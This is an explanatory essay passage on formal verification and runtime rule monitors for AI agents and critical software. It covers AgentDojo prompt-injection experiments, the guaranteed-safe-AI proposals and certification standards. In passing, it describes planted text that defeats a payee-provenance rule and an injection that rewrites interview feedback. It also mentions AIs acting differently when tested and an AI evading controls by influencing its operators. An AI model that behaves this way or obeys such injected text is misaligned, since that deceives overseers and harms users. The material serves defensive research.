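Li and colleagues built this test around rules that depend on several steps, which suits VIGIL. The four systems scored much closer together on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks in simulated offices and banks, where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL's solver takes 0.27 seconds per run, but an AI model first has to translate the written rules, which brings the total to 4.38 seconds. Translation also causes errors, as when it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar and the rule then blocked a single harmless edit.

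Checking a rule that requires approval also requires a log that records approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules, such as "no payment without earlier approval", to recorded AgentDojo runs. The rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks, but also on 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of harmless runs in the banking tasks. The logs contained no approvals, so the payment rule in effect prohibited every payment.

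Attackers can also exploit the log. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a rule about where the agent had found a payee's details. One planted line of text defeated the simple version of the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs that version would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the particular lookup that returned them stopped this attack without causing more false alarms.

General rules fit agents poorly, because the same payment can be a refund in one task and theft in another. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an AI model write new rules for each task. The model normally receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker cannot influence it through an email or web page. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount on that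 list.

To test the rules, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks where the attacks used tools that the task itself required, the rules blocked 65% of 212 attacks and the list blocked 32%.

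With rules, the agent finished only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. But when Sapien blocked a call on AgentDojo, the agent often had no other way to complete the task, and 11 of the 20 affected runs failed. On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because the AI model had to write the rules. Checks in ordinary code took less than a millisecond.

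### What the rules can and cannot express

Rules can cover which tools an agent uses, with what arguments, in what order and with whose permission. They can also cover data flow. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a database language:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

A monitor can block any action that sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. A call that sends an email can look the same whether its text came from a public document or a secret file, so the monitor needs a record of what may have influenced each action. However, if the agent has read a secret file, the monitor may treat a later email as secret even if it contains nothing from the file.

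The guarantee also depends on the log recording every relevant action. VIGIL missed a violation in which a script made an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, because the log did not record what the script did.

A run-time rule can prevent a bad action but cannot make the agent finish its task. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses temporal logic to cover liveness as well. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), it turns the agent's plan into a state machine and checks the rules before the plan starts. If a plan included two payments of 60, such a check could find the total of 120 before any money moves.

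Nobody has a comparable rule for whether an answer is honest or a plan is harmful. Of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning. In one task, the agent had to summarise interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wanted to turn a rejection into "strong hire". The agent would use the right tool on the right file but write the wrong words. A false statement in the agent's final reply is even harder to stop, because it involves no tool call.

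A rule can check a measurable part of such a requirement, such as whether every figure in a summary also appears in the source. That rule would still accept a summary that gives the right figures but draws the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a rule can forbid an agent from buying certain chemicals, but whether a plan is harmful may depend on what people later do with its result.

Sapien can use another AI model to judge such questions, for example whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker who fools this judge still cannot get past the other rules, such as the one that fixes the recipient. But the judge's answer is not a proof, and Kurady and colleagues warn that a judge and an agent built on similar models may make the same mistake.

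## Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe

A run-time rule can block a payment, but it cannot tell whether the payment would have funded a fraud. To cover such consequences, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have proposed what they call guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build the guarantee from three parts:

- A safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
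- A world model predicts the effects of whatever the AI might do, and how uncertain those predictions are.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The proof about `transfer` needed no world model because it concerned only the numbers going into and out of the program. Proving that nobody will get hurt does require one, since harm depends on what happens in the world after the program produces its output.

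Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence in a powerful AI. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The researchers compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

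### A self-driving car in three parts

One proposed example is a self-driving car whose specification is a rulebook in which some rules outrank others. If "do not hit a person" outranks "stay in your lane", the car may cross the line to avoid a cyclist. A smaller set of core rules must hold even in conditions the car was not designed for, such as heavy snow.

The world model describes the road, the weather, the other parts of the car and the people nearby. Engineers write some of it by hand and fit the rest to data. Since nobody can predict what each pedestrian will do, the model can include everything a pedestrian might do, and the verifier has to check every possibility.

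Suppose that, in the model, pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car needs two seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can cover 6 metres in that time. To prove that the moving car never hits anyone, the verifier must show that the car drives this fast only when everybody is more than 6 metres from its path. People walking 2 metres from the lane could step into it within two-thirds of a second, so the car must be able to stop in that time, which limits it to 12 km/h.

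Few people would want such a car. The engineers could assume instead that people on the pavement stay there, and the car could then drive at normal speeds. But the model would sometimes be wrong, and the guarantee has to allow for that. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

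```
(1 - ε)^n
```

If the car makes ten decisions a second on a half-hour trip, n is 18,000. With an ε of one in a million, the formula gives 98.2%, so the car might break the rule on one trip in 56. The real risk would be lower, because most errors in the model would not lead to a collision, but the proof does not show how much lower.

To guarantee at most one violation in a million trips, ε would have to be about one in 18 billion. If errors were independent, engineers who wanted to confirm this with 95% confidence from observation alone would need about 170 years of driving without a single model error, or two months with 1,000 cars driving day and night.

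Even then, the estimate would hold only while conditions stayed the same. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem as an objection to ordinary testing, because people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. They therefore want the car to check the model's assumptions as it drives and switch to a backup if an assumption fails, as in the simplex architecture.

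### Weaker and stronger versions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide. These are examples from their scales:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | People judge the system by intuition | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A complete statement of everything people might want |
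| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A known limit on how much remains unchecked after a given time | A proof short enough for people to read |

Only the top three of the 11 levels for verifiers give strong guarantees, and fuzzing is not among them.

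In 2024, the researchers expected AI to do much of the proving. As a precaution, they suggested training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would learn little about the outside world. General-purpose models now write proofs millions of lines long without these restrictions.

### The stronger case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that it will soon be technically feasible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, "to provably satisfy human-specified requirements". They call this "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". In their proposal, AI would write the proofs. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, would help turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that tools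 can verify.

The scheme starts with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, which would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications and a protocol that reveals tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs would rely on the proofs for the parts. Possible products include AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens.

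The Rowhammer attack shows why proponents want proofs to cover hardware as well as software. By repeatedly reading certain memory cells, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells and use this to steal cryptographic keys. A proof about the software would not prevent this, because it holds only if memory keeps what the program stores. Omohundro says that attackers are winning against the defences people have designed so far, and he wants chips that provably behave as their digital design specifies.

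Proof is attractive because the defender does not have to anticipate each attack. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* suggests that proof may be the strongest protection against superintelligent systems, whose plans people could not foresee. But proof only rules out attacks that would violate the specification and that rely on behavior the model covers. Rowhammer, which exploits a physical flaw in memory chips, falls outside the model.

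### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, while the threats are in the physical world, for which nobody has a complete set of rules. JPL formally checked the Perseverance rover's software for internal bugs before it landed on Mars in 2021, but the check did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so without any software failures, about 40% would still have failed.

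The second objection is that the relevant parts of the world are too complex to model. Dickson says that predicting whether an unfamiliar virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting state of whatever it models, and taking these measurements for people is not feasible. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

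Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the DNA synthesizer on the bench is the one described in the proof and has no hidden defect or back door. A user cannot inspect the machine when a chatbot runs on a company's server. Proofs about physical systems would therefore need continuous inspections too.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but sees little sign that it will soon solve the problems of modelling and measurement. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with this view, because they show rapid progress in proving theorems about software, where people had already written down the rules.

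### Which objections hold

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to people who prefer testing, but the assumptions could still be false. They also point out that the laws of physics are already accurate enough for anything today's AI systems do. They admit that the computations would be immense, and that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells.

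They also argue that good enough models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself predict the world well. But an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI may also make its predictions inside a network that nobody can audit.

Omohundro's side replies that people should design systems they can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. seL4 shows that this can work for software, but the approach does not help with human bodies or elections, which nobody can redesign. Omohundro claims that complex systems without proofs are likely to have weaknesses that powerful AI will find. He denies claiming that formal methods can "magically find the rules" for any desired safety property. If he is right about the weaknesses, proofs are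 needed, but that does not mean anyone can produce them.

Starting with narrow tasks avoids much of the difficulty. One commenter on Dickson's post replied that stopping a synthesizer from making certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. The machine can compare each order with a list. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose this, but Dickson also quotes a broader goal from their paper, to keep the risk of harmful uses below a set limit for any given sequence. Dickson's objection about modelling bodies applies to this broader goal but not to the list.

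| Claim to prove | How far Dickson's objections hold |
|---|---|
| Nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials | Hardly at all for the software, since people wrote its rules. Someone still has to check that the hardware matches its design |
| A DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on a fixed list | As above, and the proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list |
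| A car hits nobody in the scenarios described | Partly. The result is a limit on the probability of failure, and its size depends on measurements of how often the model is wrong |
| An AI's advice never harms anyone | Fully at present. Nobody has a formal definition of harm, or a model of what people will do with the advice |

Tegmark and Omohundro's narrow products mostly fall into the first two rows, but their claim about controlling AGI depends on much more. It would require proofs that an AI cannot get around its controls by influencing the people who operate them.

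### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when the 2024 paper appeared. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI* how the programme had changed by May 2026.

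ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It intended this to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which would keep it within verified limits. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and aims to make society more resilient to AI. Because AI was also advancing faster than expected, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have fine-tuned AI models and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

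Some of these tools are for systems that contain neural networks, such as a controller that keeps a power grid stable. Proving properties of such a system directly may be infeasible, so the programme is interested in neural certificates, where an AI trains a second network to assign a number to each state of the grid. If the number falls at every step until the grid is stable, the grid must settle down, much as a falling quantity proves that a loop ends. Finding a suitable network may take a huge search, but checking it takes far less computation.

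The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme, as evidence that verified components can resist attack. In HACMS, seL4 and other verified software withstood professional attackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This supports the plan to secure software but does not test the original idea of a gatekeeper for advanced AI.

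Ammann also lists some of Dickson's concerns as open problems. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question and not another one. The programme tries not to rely on blind trust in AI, but how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

### Securing the surroundings or proving the behaviour

Much of the current work protects the computers that AI runs on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project involving researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, which ARIA funds through its cybersecurity call. The team recently began building verified software for running language models. It wants to prevent both attacks that shut the service down and leaks between customers whose requests share a processor.

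RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* designs a whole facility to protect AI models from the most capable hostile states. The design combines one-way data links with formally verified protocols between separate parts of the system. It limits connectivity, and operators cannot freely change the software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that securing even the parts that people can define formally would leave AI agents fewer weaknesses to exploit.

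AI has made such work much cheaper, at least for experts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one formal-methods specialist, using AI agents on consumer subscriptions, took five weeks to build a system from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Each layer was verified to some degree, though not all to the same standard. The paper does not claim that other researchers could do the same.

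Proofs about an AI's behaviour are much less advanced. A keynote at PLDI, a programming languages conference, presented methods that certify language models against risks such as insecure code and catastrophic conversations. According to PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), these methods give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or attempts to provoke bad behaviour. But like the bounds on replies to single prompts, the certificates cover only what a model writes, not what happens after someone reads it. Similarly, a verified data centre could keep thieves from stealing a model and still deliver, exactly as specified, a reply that persuades an employee to switch off the safeguards.

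## Turning the methods into a requirement

A bank that buys its payment software can enforce only the terms of its contract with the supplier, and a regulator only its written rules. Aircraft makers, railways and buyers of security products have worked for years under rules that variously require formal methods, recommend them, or only accept them as evidence.

### What existing standards ask for

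| Standard | Used for | Status of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with its supplement DO-333 | Aircraft | Credited: a supplier may use proof in place of some tests |
| EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 | Railways | Highly recommended for the most critical software, but a supplier can choose an approved alternative |
| IEC 61508 | Safety systems in general | Highly recommended for the most critical software, but loosely defined |
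| Common Criteria, top level | Security products | Required, but only for products that somebody submits at that level |

Under the aircraft standard of 1992, a supplier who wanted to use formal methods had to convince the certification authority to accept them as an "alternate method", according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). DO-333 made them a recognised option. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain what a supplier has to do in return. Tests must come with a measure of how much of the code they ran. This measure makes no sense for a proof, so the supplier does four other things:

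1. Show that every requirement has a proof, and justify every assumption behind it.
2. Show that the requirements specify an output for every input. If the contract for `transfer` covered only different accounts, this step would reveal that nobody had decided what a self-transfer should do.
3. Show that each output depends only on the inputs that the design allows.
4. Look for code that no requirement calls for. People have to do this partly by review, because no practical tool finds all such code.

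These steps can still miss a requirement that everybody forgot. If the proof is about source code, the supplier must also show that the proof's conclusions hold for the compiled program. A supplier can instead claim credit for a proof about the compiled program, but this adds an objective about checking the verification results, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains.

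The railway standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), has five levels, from Basic Integrity up to level 4. For checking components, it recommends formal proof at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4. A supplier who skips a highly recommended technique normally has to explain why. But the standard also lists approved combinations of techniques, which the assessor must accept if the supplier has applied them correctly. At levels 3 and 4, one combination consists of formal proof, testing and a measure of test coverage. The other replaces the proof with static analysis, such as tracing how data flows through the code, so even the most critical railway software can meet the standard without formal proof. Assertions are also highly recommended at levels 3 and 4, but some approved combinations omit them.

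The same standard advises against using AI in safety software at levels 1 to 4. *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body, EVS, describes a draft amendment that would clarify that this advice does not strictly apply to support tools. An AI that writes proofs would presumably count as a support tool, since it does not run on the train.

The term "formal methods" is a problem in IEC 61508 because, as *The Use of Formal Methods* points out, it covers a whole class of techniques and no IEC standard defines it. A company could claim to have used formal methods because a summer intern checked the design in a proof assistant, even if she misread the requirements or the company later changed the design. The chapter instead lists 26 tasks for which mature methods exist, such as proving that source code meets its design. An assessor can then ask which of these tasks the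 supplier did and look at the results.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven levels. The names of levels 5 and 6 include "semi-formally verified", and level 7 is called "formally verified design and tested". A formal model can take a lot of work. One requirement in the 2022 edition calls for a model of all of a product's security functions, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *SPM interpretation for CC:2022 transition* (2024). A buyer also needs to check whether the certificate covers the code or only the design.

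### What proof has cost and saved in aviation

Moy and Ledinot report that projects under the aircraft standard can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They also say that from 1992 to 2013 nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. Suppliers had mostly relied on testing, so this record is evidence for the standard as a whole, not for proof in particular.

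At Airbus, engineers write preconditions and postconditions for each C function during design, and a tool then proves that the code meets them. These proofs have replaced some of the unit tests for critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Airbus found that proof took less effort overall than testing, particularly during maintenance, but the article gives no figures.

Dassault does give figures, for the flight controls of its Falcon business jets. Engineers had to show that a few hundred internal conditions, mostly ranges of values, hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Doing this by hand took about a person-month for every release. Setting up tools to prove the conditions took about as long, but engineers can rerun the proofs on later releases, which saves about a person-month on each release after the first. A major change to the algorithms may require an expert's help again. The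 proofs replaced manual analysis, not tests. Employees of both aircraft makers and of AdaCore, which sells verification tools, helped write the paper.

### What the law asks for

General laws on software require less than these standards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires digital products to have security that fits their risks and to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither act requires a formal specification or a proof. In February 2024, the White House's cyber office issued nonbinding advice that urged developers to adopt memory-safe languages and described formal methods as a useful complement.

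A buyer who wants a formal specification therefore usually has to ask for one in the contract.

### A requirement for the transfer service

The bank could use the following wording, which is meant to let an auditor answer the six questions in the section on audits. The numbers are examples.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | Whatever request arrives, the total of all balances stays the same, no balance becomes negative, a balance falls only if the account's owner sent the request, and a request that the bank has already carried out changes nothing. A new, valid request moves exactly `amount` from payer to receiver and changes no other balance. A self-transfer changes nothing |
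| Meaning of "valid" | The owner of the paying account sent the request, both accounts exist, and the amount is above zero and no more than the payer's balance |
| Scope | `handle`, `transfer` and all other code that can change a balance, in the version that the bank runs, with any number of requests arriving at once |
| Assumptions | The supplier lists them all, such as "the database never loses a completed write", and names a test or monitor for each |
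| Method | A machine-checked proof that the properties hold when the service handles one request at a time. Model checking of the locks with at least three accounts and three overlapping requests, and tests that try many thread orders in the real code. In the live system, a check of both balances on every transfer and of the total every night |
| Evidence | The code, the specification, the proof, the exact versions of all tools, a list of axioms and unproved lemmas, and a script that reruns every check |
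| Who reruns it | An auditor chosen by the bank, on the auditor's own machine. The auditor first runs the script on five versions with planted faults, one of them the self-transfer bug. The script must reject all five |
| Repeat | After any change to the code in scope, the specification, the compiler or an assumption, and after any incident in which a property fails. An urgent security fix may go live first, but the supplier must repeat the checks within 14 days |

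A service that refused every request would satisfy the first sentence of the property, so the second sentence has to specify what a valid request achieves.

The wording still leaves a gap, because only the thread-order tests or the live system's checks could reveal a lock missing from the code. The bank could demand a proof about how the code handles overlapping requests, but far fewer suppliers could deliver one.

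### Meeting a requirement on paper

Badly worded requirements let a supplier comply without making the software safer:

| What the contract says | An easy way to comply | A repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Use formal methods" | Prove that a function for formatting dates never crashes | Name the properties and the code |
| "Include two assertions in every function" | Write `assert amount = amount` twice | Require the checks to reject faults that the auditor plants |
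| "Prove that `transfer` meets its contract" | Add the precondition that the accounts differ, and let `handle` pass on self-transfers | Put the contract on `handle`, with no precondition |
| "Prove that there are no run-time errors" | Do exactly that, and leave the self-transfer bug in place | State what must happen to the money |
| "Deliver verified software" | Verify version 1.0 and ship version 1.1 | Tie the proof to the version in use |

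A supplier can also write a weak contract in good faith. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that adds an item to the front of a list. Its first contract guaranteed only that some list would exist afterwards. This was true and provable, but it did not specify the new list's length. A second function, which counts the items, required the list to be short enough for the count to fit in an ordinary integer. The first contract was too weak to prove that a program calling one function and then the other met this precondition. The researchers replaced it with a precise guarantee that the new list is the old list with the item in front.

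The equivalent for the bank would be a contract that guarantees only that every account "has some balance" after a transfer. A buyer can detect contracts this weak by asking the supplier to prove a property of a series of calls from the contracts alone.

### Machine-checked assurance cases

Besides a proof, the bank needs an argument that the theorem covers what the bank cares about and that the assumptions hold. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes how an assurance case sets out this reasoning as claims, each with an argument and evidence, so that a sceptical reviewer can challenge each step. For the bank, the top claim might be that transfers never create money, supported by claims about the proof, the locks and the database.

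Having a safety case does not make a system safe. In 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and the resulting fire killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry concluded that a properly made one would have prevented the loss. Shankar and colleagues argue that the document drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from sources of ignition. They recommend designs whose safety argument is short enough that a flaw in it would be obvious.

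Li and colleagues built a system called Accord, in which AI agents produce much of an assurance case for a library written in C. It works in five steps:

1. The agents read the requirements and the code, and describe in ordinary language what each function needs and promises. A person reviews this description.
2. The agents translate it into contracts in Rocq.
3. For most libraries, they also write an interface protocol, which states the order in which a program may call the functions and what each call leaves behind for the next.
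4. They prove that every function meets its contract and that the contracts support the protocol. If a proof fails because a contract is wrong, they revise the contract.
5. A person compares the final contracts and protocol with the requirements.

Across seven cases, Accord proved memory safety for 259 functions with 6,626 lines of C. The Rocq files total about 500,000 lines, or about 76 per line of C. The team estimates that human review took between ten minutes and eight hours per case, and 25.65 hours in total. The agents also proved functional correctness in two cases. In one of these, a digital signature scheme, the proofs rest on additional assumptions about its random sampling and an external hash function.

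The procedure seems to matter as well as the AI model. Accord proved all 25 functions in a hashing library, while the same model, working as an ordinary coding agent with a fixed goal, proved 19. But Accord used about eight times as many tokens, and each system ran only once, so the gap may not be due to the procedure alone.

A human reviewer found a bug in a module for another signature scheme. The AI had added a precondition that a program must choose the algorithm before supplying random data. The reviewer asked what would happen in the other order. A program could supply an empty buffer and then choose an algorithm that expects 16 bytes, and a later read would run past the end of the buffer. If the reviewer had accepted the precondition, the proof would have been valid but the bug would have remained. The library's developers have since fixed it.

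Li and colleagues warn that such reviews may miss omissions. The reviewers were engineers and doctoral students. A bank's auditor, who would start out knowing less about the code and the tools, might need longer.

### Checking code that the supplier keeps secret

The model requirement makes the supplier hand over its code, which many suppliers would refuse to do. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a way to check secret code using a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that can run a program in isolation and sign a statement about which program it ran. The statement identifies files by their digests, short codes that in practice differ for any two files. The bank could use it like this:

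1. The supplier runs a build program in the protected environment. The result is a signed certificate that source code with digest A compiles to a program with digest B.
2. The supplier runs an audit program in the same way. A second certificate states that source code with digest A passed a particular check.
3. The bank's payment server produces a signed statement that it is running a program with digest B.

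The bank concludes that the running program comes from source code that passed the check, without seeing the program or its source code. The build and audit programs must be open to inspection. In a formal audit, the proof can stay secret, but the theorem and its axioms must be public so that the bank knows what the supplier has proved.

A supplier could run twenty audits and show the bank only the one that passed, so Imamura advises buyers to specify the audit in advance. The signatures can also be forged. Researchers have extracted signing keys from current processors by tapping the memory connection with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party, such as a cloud company, to host the audits.

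The working prototype only checks the syntax of a Python script, runs a standard security scanner on it and produces the audit certificate. It does not check a formal proof or demonstrate the whole chain from source code to running server.

### The case for a mandate

When payment software fails, many of the people who lose money had no say in choosing it. A supplier that spends less on verification keeps the savings, while customers and other banks bear much of the loss. Open-source software has a similar problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting society against AI-assisted attacks, notes that everyone who uses a library such as OpenSSL would benefit from verifying it, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost. A legal duty could correct this if it fell on the companies that sell products containing the library, rather than on the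 maintainers, some of whom are volunteers and might stop maintaining it.

AI has made the problem more urgent. In a single month of 2026, Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser, more than in the previous 15 months combined. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, which sells formal verification, argues that attackers with similar tools need only one bug while defenders must find them all, so critical software must be proved correct. Its example is awkward because browsers are among the hardest programs to prove correct, and Chrome has about 50 million lines of code. The argument is stronger for small components, such as the code that keeps one web page from reading another's data.

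Proofs are taking less work, which also favours a mandate, but it is uncertain how far the work will fall for large programs. The essay on cyber resilience estimates from seL4 and similar projects that the work grows with the square of the code's length. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, 100,000 lines take 2,000, or 200 if AI makes people ten times as productive.

Accord's results suggest slower growth. Its largest case had 20 times as much code as its smallest, so the square rule would predict a factor of 400, but the Rocq files were 24 times as long and the AI used 70 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough, since the programs and AI models differed. The properties were also mostly about memory, so proving full correctness for a large system could still follow the square rule.

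### The case against a mandate

Much of the software a mandate would be meant to protect is old. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a language from 1959 that exists in many incompatible versions. Researchers in the 1990s tried to define its exact meaning but covered only "40% of COBOL", according to the essay. Without such a definition, nobody can prove anything about a COBOL program. The original programmers have often left, so it may be unclear what the program should do. AI could translate the code into a newer language, but somebody would have to show that the translation behaves the same way.

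A mandate would also need more people who can write and judge specifications than there are now. AI can draft specifications, but its drafts still leave out requirements. A rule that demands proof by a fixed date would push suppliers to prove whatever is easiest, and the resulting certificates could do harm if banks relied on them and dropped other precautions.

Verification can delay urgent repairs too. CENELEC acknowledges that a security threat calls for a fast update, but that safety software needs thorough testing and approval before any update. The 14-day rule in the model requirement is one compromise, though it means running unproved code for two weeks.

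It is easier for a law to make suppliers produce verified software than to get people to use it. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but it has few users compared with OpenSSL, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with miTLS.

AI weakens some of these objections more than others. It can help update a proof after a change, but it is much less useful to a bank that does not know what its old software is supposed to do.

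### Schemes in between

The railway standard avoids part of the legacy problem by applying in full only to new software and to existing systems that undergo major modifications. Only its maintenance rules apply to minor changes. But the oldest code can stay exempt from the full requirements for decades, and a supplier may avoid a needed redesign because it would trigger them.

Under DO-333, proof is optional, but a supplier that proves a property can skip some tests. Companies therefore adopt proof where it saves them money, as Airbus did. This approach needs no enforcement, but it works only where the law already requires expensive testing, and most software companies have no compulsory tests.

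A rule for software in general could set tiers according to who would be harmed and how much code can cause the harm:

| Tier | Example | What the rule demands |
|---|---|---|
| All products | A household budgeting app | A memory-safe language or sanitizers during testing, and checks on data from outsiders |
| Failure harms people who did not choose the product | A bank's payment system | Formally stated properties, generated tests or model checking, and an independent rerun |
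| A small component on which the safety or money of many people depends | The ledger inside that system | A machine-checked proof of named properties, under terms like those of the model requirement |

Suppliers would have a reason to draw the boundaries so that as little code as possible falls into the top tier. A supplier might define the "ledger" as `transfer` alone and leave out `handle`, where requests with negative amounts get through. The rule should therefore specify the loss to be prevented and put all the code that can cause it in the top tier. Deciding which code can cause the loss takes judgment, and the person who decides should not work for the supplier.
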